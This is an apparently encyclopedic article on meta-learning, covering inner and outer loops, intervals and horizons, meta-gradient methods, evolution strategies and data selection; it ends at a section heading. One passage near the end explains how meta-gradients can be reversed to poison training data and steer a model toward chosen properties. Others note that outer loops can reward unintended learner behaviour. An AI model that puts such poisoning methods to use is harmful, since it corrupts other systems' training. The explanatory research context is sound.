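# Meta-learning as an outer loop over inner learning: intervals, tasks, and single-task and multi-task setups

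## The two loops and the terms that describe them

Meta-learning, informally called "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which one learning process improves another. The process being improved is ordinary learning, such as a neural network learning to classify images or a program learning to play a game. The other process runs it many times, or follows one long run, and uses the results to change how it learns. Some researchers want a system that can learn a new task from a few examples. Others want to improve training on a single task, for instance so that an engineer doesn't have to tune the settings by hand.

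The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes meta-learning, which improves a learning algorithm over many learning episodes, from ordinary machine learning, which improves predictions over many data points. It also notes that researchers use the term "meta-learning" inconsistently.

### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function containing a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data. For a network that predicts house prices it could be the average squared gap between the predicted price and the real one. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

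$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here ∇L is the gradient and α, the learning rate, sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the data, which makes the gradient noisy but quick to compute.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that governs training but that gradient descent does not change. Other hyperparameters include the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages the network from memorising its training data) and the choice of update rule, such as Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. Good values depend on the task. Engineers usually find them by running an outer loop around the training loop, in which they train several times with different values and compare the results on validation data, which the network did not train on.

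Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset. The network, now called a policy, chooses actions in an environment and receives rewards, and training raises the total reward instead of lowering a loss. What follows applies to both settings, with the sign reversed for reinforcement learning.

### One loop inside another

Meta-learning automates the outer loop. In the vocabulary of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, learning runs in an inner loop, while an outer loop treats the outcomes of the inner loop as data from which to learn which ways of learning work best. The quantities that the outer loop adjusts are the meta-parameters, written φ, and one adjustment is an outer step. The measure of success that guides it is the meta-objective, or outer loss. In outline:

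```
choose initial meta-parameters φ
repeat:
    pick one or more tasks
    for each task:
        start a learner with parameters θ, or resume one
        repeat k times:
            θ ← inner step on the task, made in the way φ prescribes
        score the learner with the outer loss
    φ ← outer step, based on the scores
```

The contents of φ vary widely. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, φ holds the values that θ has before the first inner step. φ can also be a learning rate. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the whole update rule with a small neural network g, known as a learned optimiser. An inner step became θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + g(∇f(θ<sub>t</sub>), φ), where f is the loss and φ holds the parameters of g.

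Papers use different names for the two loops. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), a paper on learned optimisers, adds the prefixes "inner-" and "outer-" to its terms, as in "inner-loss" and "outer-parameters". This is clumsy but makes clear which loop each term refers to. Other papers use "base" and "meta", or "lower" and "upper".

Mathematicians call the arrangement bilevel optimisation, because one minimisation problem sits inside another as a constraint. For M tasks, each with training data and validation data, it reads:

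$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta_i^*(\phi),\, D_i^{\text{val}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_i^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{inner}}\big(\theta,\, \phi,\, D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

The right-hand part is inner training, which finds the parameters that minimise the inner loss on task i, given φ. The left-hand part picks the φ whose trained parameters give the lowest outer loss, summed over the tasks. The separate validation data matter because an outer loop that chose the regularisation strength to minimise training loss would turn regularisation off.

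As a simple example of the formula, let the loss be ½aθ², start at θ = 1, take one inner step, and let φ be the learning rate α. (No data is involved, so the inner and outer losses are the same function.) The gradient is aθ, so the step gives θ = 1 − αa, and the outer loss is ½a(1 − αa)². This is zero at α = 1/a, so the best learning rate is 1 for a single task with a = 1 and 0.25 for a single task with a = 4. If the outer loss is summed over both tasks, the minimum is at α = 17/65, or about 0.26. At that rate, the step brings θ close to its optimum of 0 on the steeper task, but only to about 0.74 on the flatter one. When an outer loop trains on several tasks, the learning rule it finds may therefore not be the best one for any of them.

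In practice, inner training hardly ever reaches the true minimum that the formula assumes and instead stops after some number of steps. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat θ* as a theoretical quantity and use θ′ for the parameters that training actually reaches. The formula also holds φ fixed while θ trains. Hospedales and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between a leader and a follower, in which the inner problem depends on φ but cannot change it. But many practical methods update φ during an inner run, and how often they do so then matters.

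### Interval, horizon and lifetime

Krueger and colleagues use the term "interval" for the number of inner steps between two outer steps, which is k in the pseudocode. A run of 1,000 inner steps gives 20 outer steps at an interval of 50 and 100 at an interval of 10.

The lifetime is the number of inner steps a learner takes before the procedure resets or discards it. It is 1,000 in both versions of the example. Changing the interval changes how often the outer loop intervenes during the lifetime but does not change the lifetime itself.

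The horizon is the stretch of inner learning whose results count towards an outer step. It often equals the interval, but it doesn't have to. An outer loop could act every 10 inner steps and evaluate each action over the most recent 50, so that the windows overlap. It could also act only at the end of a 1,000-step run and use results from the whole run, which makes the interval, horizon and lifetime all 1,000 steps.

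In most of the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a learner trained for a lifetime of 100 steps, but the computation behind each outer step covered a horizon of only 20. Because there was one outer step per 20-step segment, the interval was also 20, with five intervals in each lifetime. In an experiment on image styling, the lifetime was 128 steps and the horizon 32. Working from segments like this is called truncation. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) explains that without truncation, a computer must work through the whole inner run to obtain one gradient for the outer loop. Truncation introduces a bias, which is discussed later along with the wider effects of the interval.

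Results at different steps within the horizon can have different weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote their meta-objective as a weighted sum of the losses at every step, $\sum_t w_t f(\theta_t)$. Putting all the weight on the last step would have matched their aim of a good final result, but only that step would then have provided information for training the optimiser. Instead, they gave every step a weight of 1.

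The reinforcement-learning literature uses these words with other meanings. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) also refers to a lifetime, or trial, but measures it in episodes, which are single attempts at a task from start to finish. It calls the number of episodes in a lifetime the "task-horizon", H, so its horizon is a lifetime in the sense used here. It also defines the "shot", K, as the number of episodes the policy can use for free exploration before reward starts to count. In the simplest version of MAML for reinforcement learning, K is 1 and H is 2. The policy plays one episode, takes one gradient step, and plays a second episode, which is scored.

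A lifetime is also different from a task. An outer loop can train many new learners on the same task, each for one lifetime. It can also run within a single lifetime, with θ and φ changing together, which Hospedales and colleagues call online meta-optimisation. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes "multi-task" from "multi-lifetime", but notes that most work on learning general reinforcement-learning rules is both.

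### One task or many

A task is a dataset or an environment together with the loss or reward to be optimised on it. Hospedales and colleagues give nearly this definition for supervised learning, where the data include the right answers. Beck and colleagues describe the tasks in a reinforcement learning family as usually sharing the same possible states and actions but differing in rewards, starting states or how the environment responds to actions.

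In multi-task meta-learning, the task changes from one inner run to the next. During meta-training, the outer loop draws tasks from a distribution. Meta-testing then measures how well the inner loop learns tasks that the outer loop has not seen. In single-task meta-learning, every inner run uses the same task, so the sum in the formula has one term, and the test is performance on that task. Since there is no second task for checking the result, researchers usually hold out part of the training set as validation data.

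A multi-task outer loop needs a family of related tasks, which may not exist, but its computation can be spread over all the later tasks that benefit. Hospedales and colleagues point out that a single-task outer loop is worthwhile only if it improves the final result on that task or works quickly enough to help while training is still under way. Beck and colleagues sort meta-reinforcement learning by number of tasks and length of lifetime, and they know of no work that tries to speed up learning on a single task within a few episodes. A lifetime that short leaves little time to learn a better way of learning and then benefit from it.

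Experts classify the same work differently, even though the boundary between single-task and multi-task meta-learning looks clear on paper. Krueger and colleagues list the learned optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues as multi-task, as does *Gradient-based Bi-level Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Raymond's doctoral thesis, *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), gives the same paper as an example of single-task meta-learning, as do Hospedales and colleagues, whose classification Raymond adopts.

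The paper itself explains the split, because its experiments differ in kind:

| Experiment | What varied between inner runs | What the authors tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Random quadratic functions | The function to minimise | New functions from the same family |
| Small network on MNIST (handwritten digits) | Only the starting parameters and the random batches | The same problem, then networks of other shapes |
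| Image styling | The photograph, with one fixed style | New photographs, then a new style at double the resolution |

The quadratic and styling experiments are multi-task, but the MNIST experiment is single-task because the outer loop trained with the same dataset and loss throughout, so neither label describes the whole paper.

Researchers also disagree about the word "task". Andrychowicz and colleagues think in terms of functions to minimise, and a network with 40 hidden units instead of 20 gives a different function even on identical data. By the definition above, the task is still the same. Chen and colleagues distinguish the single-task and multi-task cases by the kind of knowledge learned, which is hyperparameters in the first and knowledge that spans tasks in the second. But they broaden "hyperparameter" to cover anything learned from a single task, so their distinction still depends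 on the number of tasks.

The following sections label each experiment, rather than each paper, as single-task or multi-task, depending on whether the task varied between the inner runs that trained the outer loop. The test setup usually matches the training setup, and where they differ, the label follows the training setup. For example, another experiment by Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimiser on one set of image classes and tested it on a different set. This counts as single-task meta-learning followed by a test of transfer.

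### Transfer learning, multi-task training and hyperparameter search

Transfer learning also carries something from one task to another. An engineer trains a network on a large general dataset, then fine-tunes it on a small specific one. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish this from meta-learning by its objective. The first stage of transfer learning minimises an ordinary loss that takes no account of how well fine-tuning will go, whereas the outer loss in meta-learning measures how well the inner learning goes. Beck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot cook. An engineer could train the robot in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the customer's. With meta-learning, the engineer would train it across many kitchens and score it on how fast it adapts to each, so that it learns to look for the cutlery efficiently in a new kitchen.

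Not everyone accepts the distinction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls transfer learning "metalearning with just one base learning task" and extends the term to the standard way of building language models, in which general pretraining comes before fine-tuning. The argument has some merit, since developers do revise their training choices after looking at fine-tuned models. But the development team carries out that outer loop. The training run itself has no outer step, so on the stricter definition pretraining followed by fine-tuning is transfer learning.

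Plain multi-task training is further from meta-learning, despite its name. It trains one network on several tasks by minimising their combined loss, with a single loop and no meta-objective, so that the network does well on those known tasks. Beck and colleagues note that in the reinforcement-learning version, the policy receives a description of its task, whereas a meta-learner has to find out what the task is by trying things. If the description is only an arbitrary label, a new label gives the policy no useful information about the task, but a meta-learner can still gather experience and adapt.

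Hyperparameter search is the hardest case to classify. Hospedales and colleagues leave out random search and Bayesian optimisation (which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one) because researchers rarely count them as meta-learning. Krueger and colleagues include Bayesian optimisation as a single-task method, along with population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. The broader usage is more convenient for questions of safety. Although PBT computes no gradient of an outer loss, it selects learners by their results, and this selection can shape how the surviving learners behave.

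### Origins

Hospedales and colleagues date meta-learning to two independent pieces of work in 1987. Jürgen Schmidhuber's thesis laid out a theory of self-referential learning, in which networks take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection in a network two weights, one that changed slowly and one that changed fast. The 2020 review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* traces the division into a fast inner loop and a slow outer loop to a 1990 attempt by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to learn the rule by which a synapse changes, and to a 1992 paper by Schmidhuber. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt gathered the early research in their 1998 book *Learning to Learn*. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell proposed training the outer loop by gradient descent too, passing gradients back through the inner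 learning process.

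## How an outer step is computed

The outer loop improves the meta-parameters φ by finding a change that lowers the outer loss. It can calculate this change by differentiating through the inner training, or estimate it by perturbing φ at random and comparing the results. It can also train several whole learners with different values of φ and keep the best. Differentiation gets the most information from each inner run but places the most conditions on the inner loop.

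### Differentiating through training

Suppose the learning rate α is the only meta-parameter, and inner step t is ordinary gradient descent, θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t−1</sub> − αg<sub>t</sub>, with g<sub>t</sub> the gradient at θ<sub>t−1</sub>. A small increase in α changes θ<sub>t</sub> in two ways. It lengthens step t itself, and it has already lengthened the earlier steps, so step t starts from a different point and meets a different gradient there. Let u<sub>t</sub> be the derivative of θ<sub>t</sub> with respect to α. Differentiating both sides with the product and chain rules gives

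$$u_t = u_{t-1} - g_t - \alpha H_t u_{t-1}$$

H<sub>t</sub> is the Hessian of the loss at θ<sub>t−1</sub>, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The recursion starts at u<sub>0</sub> = 0 because the starting parameters do not depend on α. After T steps, the meta-gradient is the gradient of the outer loss at θ<sub>T</sub> multiplied by u<sub>T</sub>.

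Suppose the inner and outer losses are both ½θ², with θ starting at 1 and α at 0.1, and we take two inner steps. The gradient is then θ and the Hessian is 1.

| Inner step t | g<sub>t</sub> | θ<sub>t</sub> | u<sub>t</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81 | −1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −1.8 |

The outer loss is ½ × 0.81², or about 0.328. Its gradient at θ<sub>2</sub> is 0.81, so the meta-gradient is 0.81 × −1.8 = −1.458. The negative sign means that a higher learning rate would lower the loss. One outer step of size 0.1 moves α from 0.1 to about 0.246. A new learner that starts at 1 and uses this rate reaches a loss of about 0.162 after two steps, roughly half the earlier loss. This problem is simple enough to check the meta-gradient directly, since the outer loss is ½(1 − α)⁴ and its derivative, −2(1 − α)³, is −1.458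 at α = 0.1. The recursion also works for real networks, which have no such formula.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the general version. They treat the learner as a state s<sub>t</sub>, which contains the parameters and anything else the update rule keeps, such as running averages. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one, and B<sub>t</sub> its direct derivative with respect to φ. The derivative Z<sub>t</sub> of the state with respect to φ then follows Z<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub>Z<sub>t−1</sub> + B<sub>t</sub>. In the learning-rate case, A<sub>t</sub> is I − αH<sub>t</sub> (where I is the identity matrix) and B<sub>t</sub> is −g<sub>t</sub>. Written out in full, the meta-gradient is

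$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{outer}} = \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(s_T) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{t+1}\big) B_t$$

Each term is the direct effect of φ at one inner step, propagated through all the later steps. Papers call the gradient of the outer loss with respect to φ the hypergradient, the metagradient or the outer gradient.

### Forward and reverse mode

A computer can evaluate this sum from either end. Forward mode updates Z<sub>t</sub> alongside training, as the table does by hand. It can discard old states, and it produces a meta-gradient after every inner step, so the outer loop can act at any interval. But Z<sub>t</sub> has one column for each meta-parameter, and each column is as long as the learner's state. With 5,000 meta-parameters, the computer has to store and update 5,000 columns, compared with one for a single learning rate.

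Reverse mode starts from the final gradient, 0.81 in the example, and works backwards. Step 2 contributes 0.81 × −0.9 = −0.729. Multiplying 0.81 by A<sub>2</sub>, which is 0.9, gives 0.729, so step 1 contributes 0.729 × −1 = −0.729. The total is again −1.458. Reverse mode carries one vector backwards however many meta-parameters there are, so its running time is a small multiple of the training time. Franceschi and colleagues used it to clean a training set of 5,000 handwritten digits, half of them mislabelled. Each image had its own weight in the training loss, and the outer loop adjusted all 5,000 weights to reduce the loss on correctly labelled validation images. The resulting weights identified mislabelled images.

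Reverse mode uses a lot of memory. A<sub>t</sub> and B<sub>t</sub> depend on the parameters at step t, which ordinary training has overwritten by the time the backward pass needs them. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose parameters take up a gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times during training. Storing their whole history would take tens of terabytes.

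Their remedy was to run training backwards. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a velocity, a running average of past gradients, and moves the parameters along it. With exact arithmetic, a program could undo each step and recover the previous state. But each step multiplies the velocity by a number below 1, such as 0.9, and rounding on a real computer discards the last fraction of a bit. Maclaurin and colleagues stored only those lost fractions, which reduced the memory needed by a factor of 200 at a momentum of 0.9. They used the method for single-task meta-learning on handwritten digits, optimising 800 learning rates, with separate rates for the weights and biases of each of four layers at each of 100 training steps. The optimised schedule began with large steps only in the top layer, then took larger steps in the first layer, and ended with small steps everywhere.

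Checkpointing is more widely applicable because it does not need a reversible update rule. The program saves only some of the states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea recursively in an algorithm called REPLAY. The algorithm divides training into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides each segment in the same way, working from the last to the first. Training must be deterministic so that a rerun gives exactly the same states. REPLAY computed exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

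For a run of 10,000 inner steps, the approximate requirements are as follows.

| Form of reverse mode | Copies of the parameters in storage | Forward training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Every state saved | 10,000 | One run |
| Reversible training, momentum 0.9 | 50 | One run, then the same steps undone |
| Every 100th state saved | 200, counting the segment in use | Two runs |
| REPLAY with k = 10 | 40 | Five runs |

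The backward pass also uses memory within each step, because it has to multiply a vector by the Hessian. Standard software does this by backpropagating through a backpropagation, which requires storing the intermediate results of both. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this storage. The Hessian is symmetric, so multiplying it by a vector from the left or the right gives the same numbers. The product from the right is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector, and forward mode can compute that rate without saving the intermediate results of the inner backward pass.

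They tested the change on language models with three kinds of meta-parameters: starting points, per-parameter learning rates, and weights on training examples. The memory for intermediate results fell by about 75% in four-fifths of the configurations, and the median time saving was 12%. The memory savings grew with model size in a test of models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters. The method does not reduce the storage for saved states, which still grows with the number of inner steps. The main comparison used only two, four or eight inner steps.

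### Implicit differentiation

If inner training has converged, the history is unnecessary. At a minimum θ*, the gradient of the inner loss is zero, and it has to stay zero when φ changes slightly and θ* moves with it. Differentiating this condition with respect to φ gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -H^{-1} M$$

where H is the Hessian of the inner loss at θ*, and M describes how the gradient of the inner loss with respect to θ changes with φ. Suppose the inner loss is ½(θ − 1)² + ½φθ², where φ is a regularisation strength. At φ = 1 the minimum is θ* = 0.5, H is 2 and M is 0.5, so the derivative is −0.25. The exact solution, θ* = 1/(1 + φ), has the same slope at that point.

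In a network with millions of parameters, inverting H is impossible in practice. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud approximate the inverse with a sum of powers of I − αH in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019). I − αH is the matrix A<sub>t</sub> from the learning-rate recursion, and each extra power corresponds to unrolling one more training step around the minimum. Memory use does not grow with the number of steps, because the program reuses the final parameters every time.

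One experiment compared ways of tuning a small language model by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Bayesian optimisation of seven regularisation settings reached a test perplexity of 69.3 in 100,000 seconds. Implicit differentiation reached 66.4 with the same seven settings in 18,500 seconds, and tuning about 1.7 million settings improved this only slightly, to 66.1. Extra settings can also do harm. With more than 50 million settings and only 50 validation images, implicit differentiation classified every validation image correctly but did much worse on test images.

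The formula assumes that the training gradient is exactly zero, that the inner loss has an invertible Hessian, and that θ* changes smoothly with φ. Training a large network rarely satisfies all of these conditions, and Engstrom and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to be correct without them. The method also cannot tune a learning rate. In the earlier example, training converges to θ = 0 at any learning rate α between 0 and 2, so the minimum doesn't depend on α and the implicit meta-gradient is zero. Unrolling gives a useful meta-gradient there because the learning rate affects how far training gets in two steps.

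### Exploding meta-gradients

Even an exact meta-gradient can be useless, because it contains the long product A<sub>T</sub>⋯A<sub>t+1</sub>, and long products tend to grow or shrink exponentially. Multiplying 100 factors of 1.1 gives about 13,800, while 100 factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003. Under gradient descent, a direction in which the loss has curvature h contributes a factor of 1 − αh. The absolute value of this factor is greater than 1 if h is negative or if the learning rate α is greater than 2/h.

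When such factors dominate, two learners that start almost identically end up far apart, which is the defining property of chaos. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain why this ruins the meta-gradient with a one-dimensional example, a wide bowl covered in fine ripples:

$$l(x) = 0.1\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1$$

The ripples change the height by at most 0.1 in either direction, but their slope can be as large as 0.1w/π, which grows with the frequency w. If w/π is 100, the ripples have slopes of up to 10, while the bowl has a slope of only 0.2 at x = 10. The derivative is correct at every point, but it gives almost no information about which direction the bottom of the bowl is in.

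Metz and colleagues looked for ripples in a real outer loss by using a learned optimiser to train small networks on handwritten digits. They varied the optimiser's parameters along a line and plotted the resulting loss. The curve was smooth when training lasted a few steps but had sharply curved regions when it lasted longer. Averaging the loss over small random changes to the optimiser's parameters smoothed the curve again. The variance of the meta-gradient under such changes exploded at some points on the line and grew only modestly at others. Metz and colleagues chose the starting point and direction from ten candidates to show the problem clearly, and many random directions were flat, so the experiment shows that chaos occurs but not how common it is.

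*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measured how a small change to a network's initial parameters affects its parameters after training. The product of all the A<sub>t</sub> matrices describes this effect. Training amplified the change by orders of magnitude in some directions but left it almost the same in a large group of others.

A high learning rate makes chaos more likely. Maclaurin and colleagues found that a high rate made the meta-gradient uninformative in a network trained for only 50 steps. They therefore started with low rates and stopped the outer loop when the meta-gradient began to grow. Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, keeps the numbers finite but does not restore the lost information. When Metz and colleagues differentiated through a simulation of a walking robot, no combination of clipping threshold and learning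 rate that they tried produced a useful policy. Truncation shortens the product but introduces a bias that depends on the horizon.

Another remedy is to change the inner loop. Engstrom and colleagues found that the meta-gradients of standard training routines were often infinite. They devised a test, which takes little compute, that trains a network three times with slightly different meta-parameters and scores how consistently the trained parameters move in the same direction. Widening the layers, scaling down the final output and placing the normalisation layers earlier all improved the score but slightly reduced accuracy. The score predicted how well the outer loop could optimise the meta-parameters.

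### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the product altogether. Let F(φ) be the outer loss after an inner run with meta-parameters φ. The program draws N random vectors ε<sub>i</sub>, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, and runs the inner loop twice for each, once with φ + σε<sub>i</sub> and once with φ − σε<sub>i</sub>. It then computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon_i)-F(\phi-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i$$

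and takes an outer step as if this were the meta-gradient. A perturbation that raised the loss pushes φ away from it, and one that lowered the loss pulls φ towards it. Some versions use only the positive perturbations. The one in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), for example, weights each perturbation by its normalised reward.

In the two-step example, take σ = 0.05 and suppose the random number ε is 1. The inner runs use learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05 and end with losses of about 0.261 and 0.407, which gives an estimate of −1.46, very close to the true value. If ε is 0.5, the estimate is only −0.36. A single pair of runs gives roughly ε² times the true value. The average of ε² is 1, so the estimate is right on average but noisy.

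The noise increases with the number of meta-parameters. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) shows that, for one pair of runs and a quadratic loss, the variance summed over all P meta-parameters is P + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging N independent pairs divides this variance by N. A learned optimiser with 1,000 parameters would need 1,001 pairs, or 2,002 inner runs, to bring the variance down to the squared length of the gradient.

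In exchange, ES does not need the inner loop to be differentiable, stores no training history, and can run all the perturbed learners in parallel. It also copes with chaos. Strictly, it estimates the gradient of F averaged over a small cloud of points around φ, and this averaging removes ripples much narrower than σ. In the example of Metz and colleagues, the variance of the exact derivative grew with the frequency of the ripples, but the variance of the ES estimate stayed constant because ES uses only the heights of the curve, which are bounded. σ must be large enough to remove the ripples but small enough not to blur the shape of the bowl.

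A program can combine evolution strategies (ES) with backpropagation. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* describes a method that estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss both ways and gives more weight to the estimate with the lower variance. Other variants, such as persistent evolution strategies (2021), use segments of an inner run instead of the whole run.

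Recent results on language models suggest that ES can sometimes work for very large P, although the variance formula seems to rule it out. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that ES fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using small populations, with strong results compared with reinforcement learning. ES trained the model itself and was not an outer loop, but the estimator is the same. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining needs large populations and that methods based on a single pair are unsuitable for it. Fine-tuning probably works with small populations because it can tolerate noise in directions that hardly affect the reward, whereas the formula counts noise in every direction equally. An outer loop with millions of meta-parameters might benefit in the same way, but the fine-tuning results do not establish that.

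### Selection among whole learners

The simplest outer step ranks learners by outer loss, without computing or estimating a gradient. In the two-step example, learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give final losses of 0.407, 0.328 and 0.205, so 0.2 is kept. Random search stops there, while evolutionary methods and population-based training continue with altered copies of the best learners.

Selection needs only a score for each learner, so it works for discrete choices, such as the number of layers, and for outer measures that have no derivative, such as the number of games won. Its drawback is that each inner run returns a single number, however many meta-parameters there are. Maclaurin and colleagues put the limit for gradient-free methods at 10 to 20 hyperparameters, while Lorraine and colleagues expect Bayesian optimisation to break down beyond about 100.

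With few meta-parameters, however, selection can be the better choice. Engstrom and colleagues started from a constant learning rate and used 50 meta-gradient steps to find a schedule for an image classifier. This schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 in a grid search. But a grid search can run in parallel, while meta-gradient steps must run one after another. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method for small, well-studied sets of hyperparameters.

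The methods also differ in which effects of φ they include. Automatic differentiation follows only the dependencies written into the program. If a recommender system's choices affect which users come back, but the program treats the users' data as fixed input, the meta-gradient leaves that effect out. Selection and ES include it if each learner has its own users, because a learner's final score reflects everything that happened during its run. An outer loop that uses either method can therefore reward behaviour that nobody wrote into the inner or outer loss.

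### Meta-gradients at large scale

Meta-gradients have the clearest advantage when there are very many meta-parameters, and the largest recent applications use them to choose training data. In Google DeepMind's *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the meta-parameters are the 50 million parameters of a network that scores training examples. The scores determine how much weight each example has in the inner training of eight language models with 400 million parameters each. The outer loss is the prediction error on held-out text from the same dataset, which makes this single-task meta-learning. The outer loop backpropagates through only two inner steps, using the mixed-mode method of Kemaev and colleagues. Calian and colleagues also tried one, four and eight steps, and found that two gave very similar results to four and eight.

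They then used the scores to filter data for new models. With the best dataset and measure, a billion-parameter model needed 46.6% less computation, including filtering, to match the final performance of an unfiltered run. Training the scoring network took 58.4% as much computation as one unfiltered run, so at that rate the savings would exceed it by the second model. The benefit was greatest on poorly filtered data. On C4, which its makers had already filtered stringently, the improvement was minor, and on some measures the filtered run never caught up with the unfiltered one.

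Engstrom and colleagues instead differentiate through the entire training run. They start with a random selection of data and calculate how the final loss on a target set would change if each candidate example had slightly more weight at one chosen training step. Then, for a random subset of the candidates, they add a copy of each example that would lower the loss and remove a copy of each that would raise it. They retrain and repeat. In a competition on choosing data for image-and-text models, the method beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten a random selection.

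The method also chose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Compared with using all the data, this raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. There were signs of overfitting, as in the experiments of Lorraine and colleagues, because the outer loop was adjusting 270,679 counts to suit only a handful of target examples.

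An attacker can use the same calculation with the sign reversed. Engstrom and colleagues altered 1,000 of the 40,000 training images for a classifier, following the meta-gradient towards a higher validation loss. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. They calculated the changes on a network modified to give smooth meta-gradients, but the altered images also lowered a standard network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker therefore doesn't need control over the victim's training procedure. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) extends the approach to text written from scratch, using meta-gradients to produce training data that gives a language model chosen properties, including quite unusual ones.

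## What the interval and the horizon change

With a fixed budget of inner steps, a shorter interval allows more outer steps. It also lets the outer loop adjust the meta-parameters while a learner trains, for instance by lowering the learning rate once progress slows.

The horizon determines what those outer steps reward. Engineers usually want a good result at the end of a full training run, which may last hundreds of thousands of steps. A horizon of the same length measures this directly, but every outer step then requires a full run. A horizon of 50 steps takes very little compute, but it rewards any change that lowers the loss within 50 steps, including changes that do harm later.

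Short evaluations are also noisier. *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that training curves became erratic at shorter intervals, because less training gave a less reliable measure of each learner's hyperparameters. Adding learners can average out this noise, but it cannot remove a bias toward short-term gains, because the outer loop still scores every learner too early.

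Population-based training (PBT) trains with new hyperparameters for one interval before the next ranking, so a longer interval also means a longer horizon. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), the interval was between 1 and 10 million agent steps.

Learned optimisers can separate the interval from the horizon. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) took an outer step every 50 inner steps but credited each change to the optimiser with its effects over a whole run of 100 to 2,000 steps. VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, took one outer step per run. The same choice applies to learned reinforcement-learning rules, such as those in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025). *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues,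 2024) took one outer step per lifetime and scored each learner only on its final performance.

| Method | Interval | Horizon | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning, simplest MAML | 1 inner step | 1 inner step | New learner after every outer step |
| PBT for reinforcement learning | 1 to 10 million agent steps | Same as the interval | None, but copies of the best learners replace the worst |
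| Learned optimiser, Celo2 | 50 inner steps | The run so far, up to 2,000 steps | New learner at the end of each run |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule, Jackson and colleagues | One lifetime | One lifetime | New learner after every outer step |
| Bayesian optimisation | One full training run | One full training run | New learner for every trial |

Biological evolution, if it counts as an outer loop, has a very long interval, with a lifetime of learning between outer steps. The interval also matters for safety, because a shorter one can make a learner more likely to pursue incentives that its own training signal did not expose.

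### Short-horizon bias

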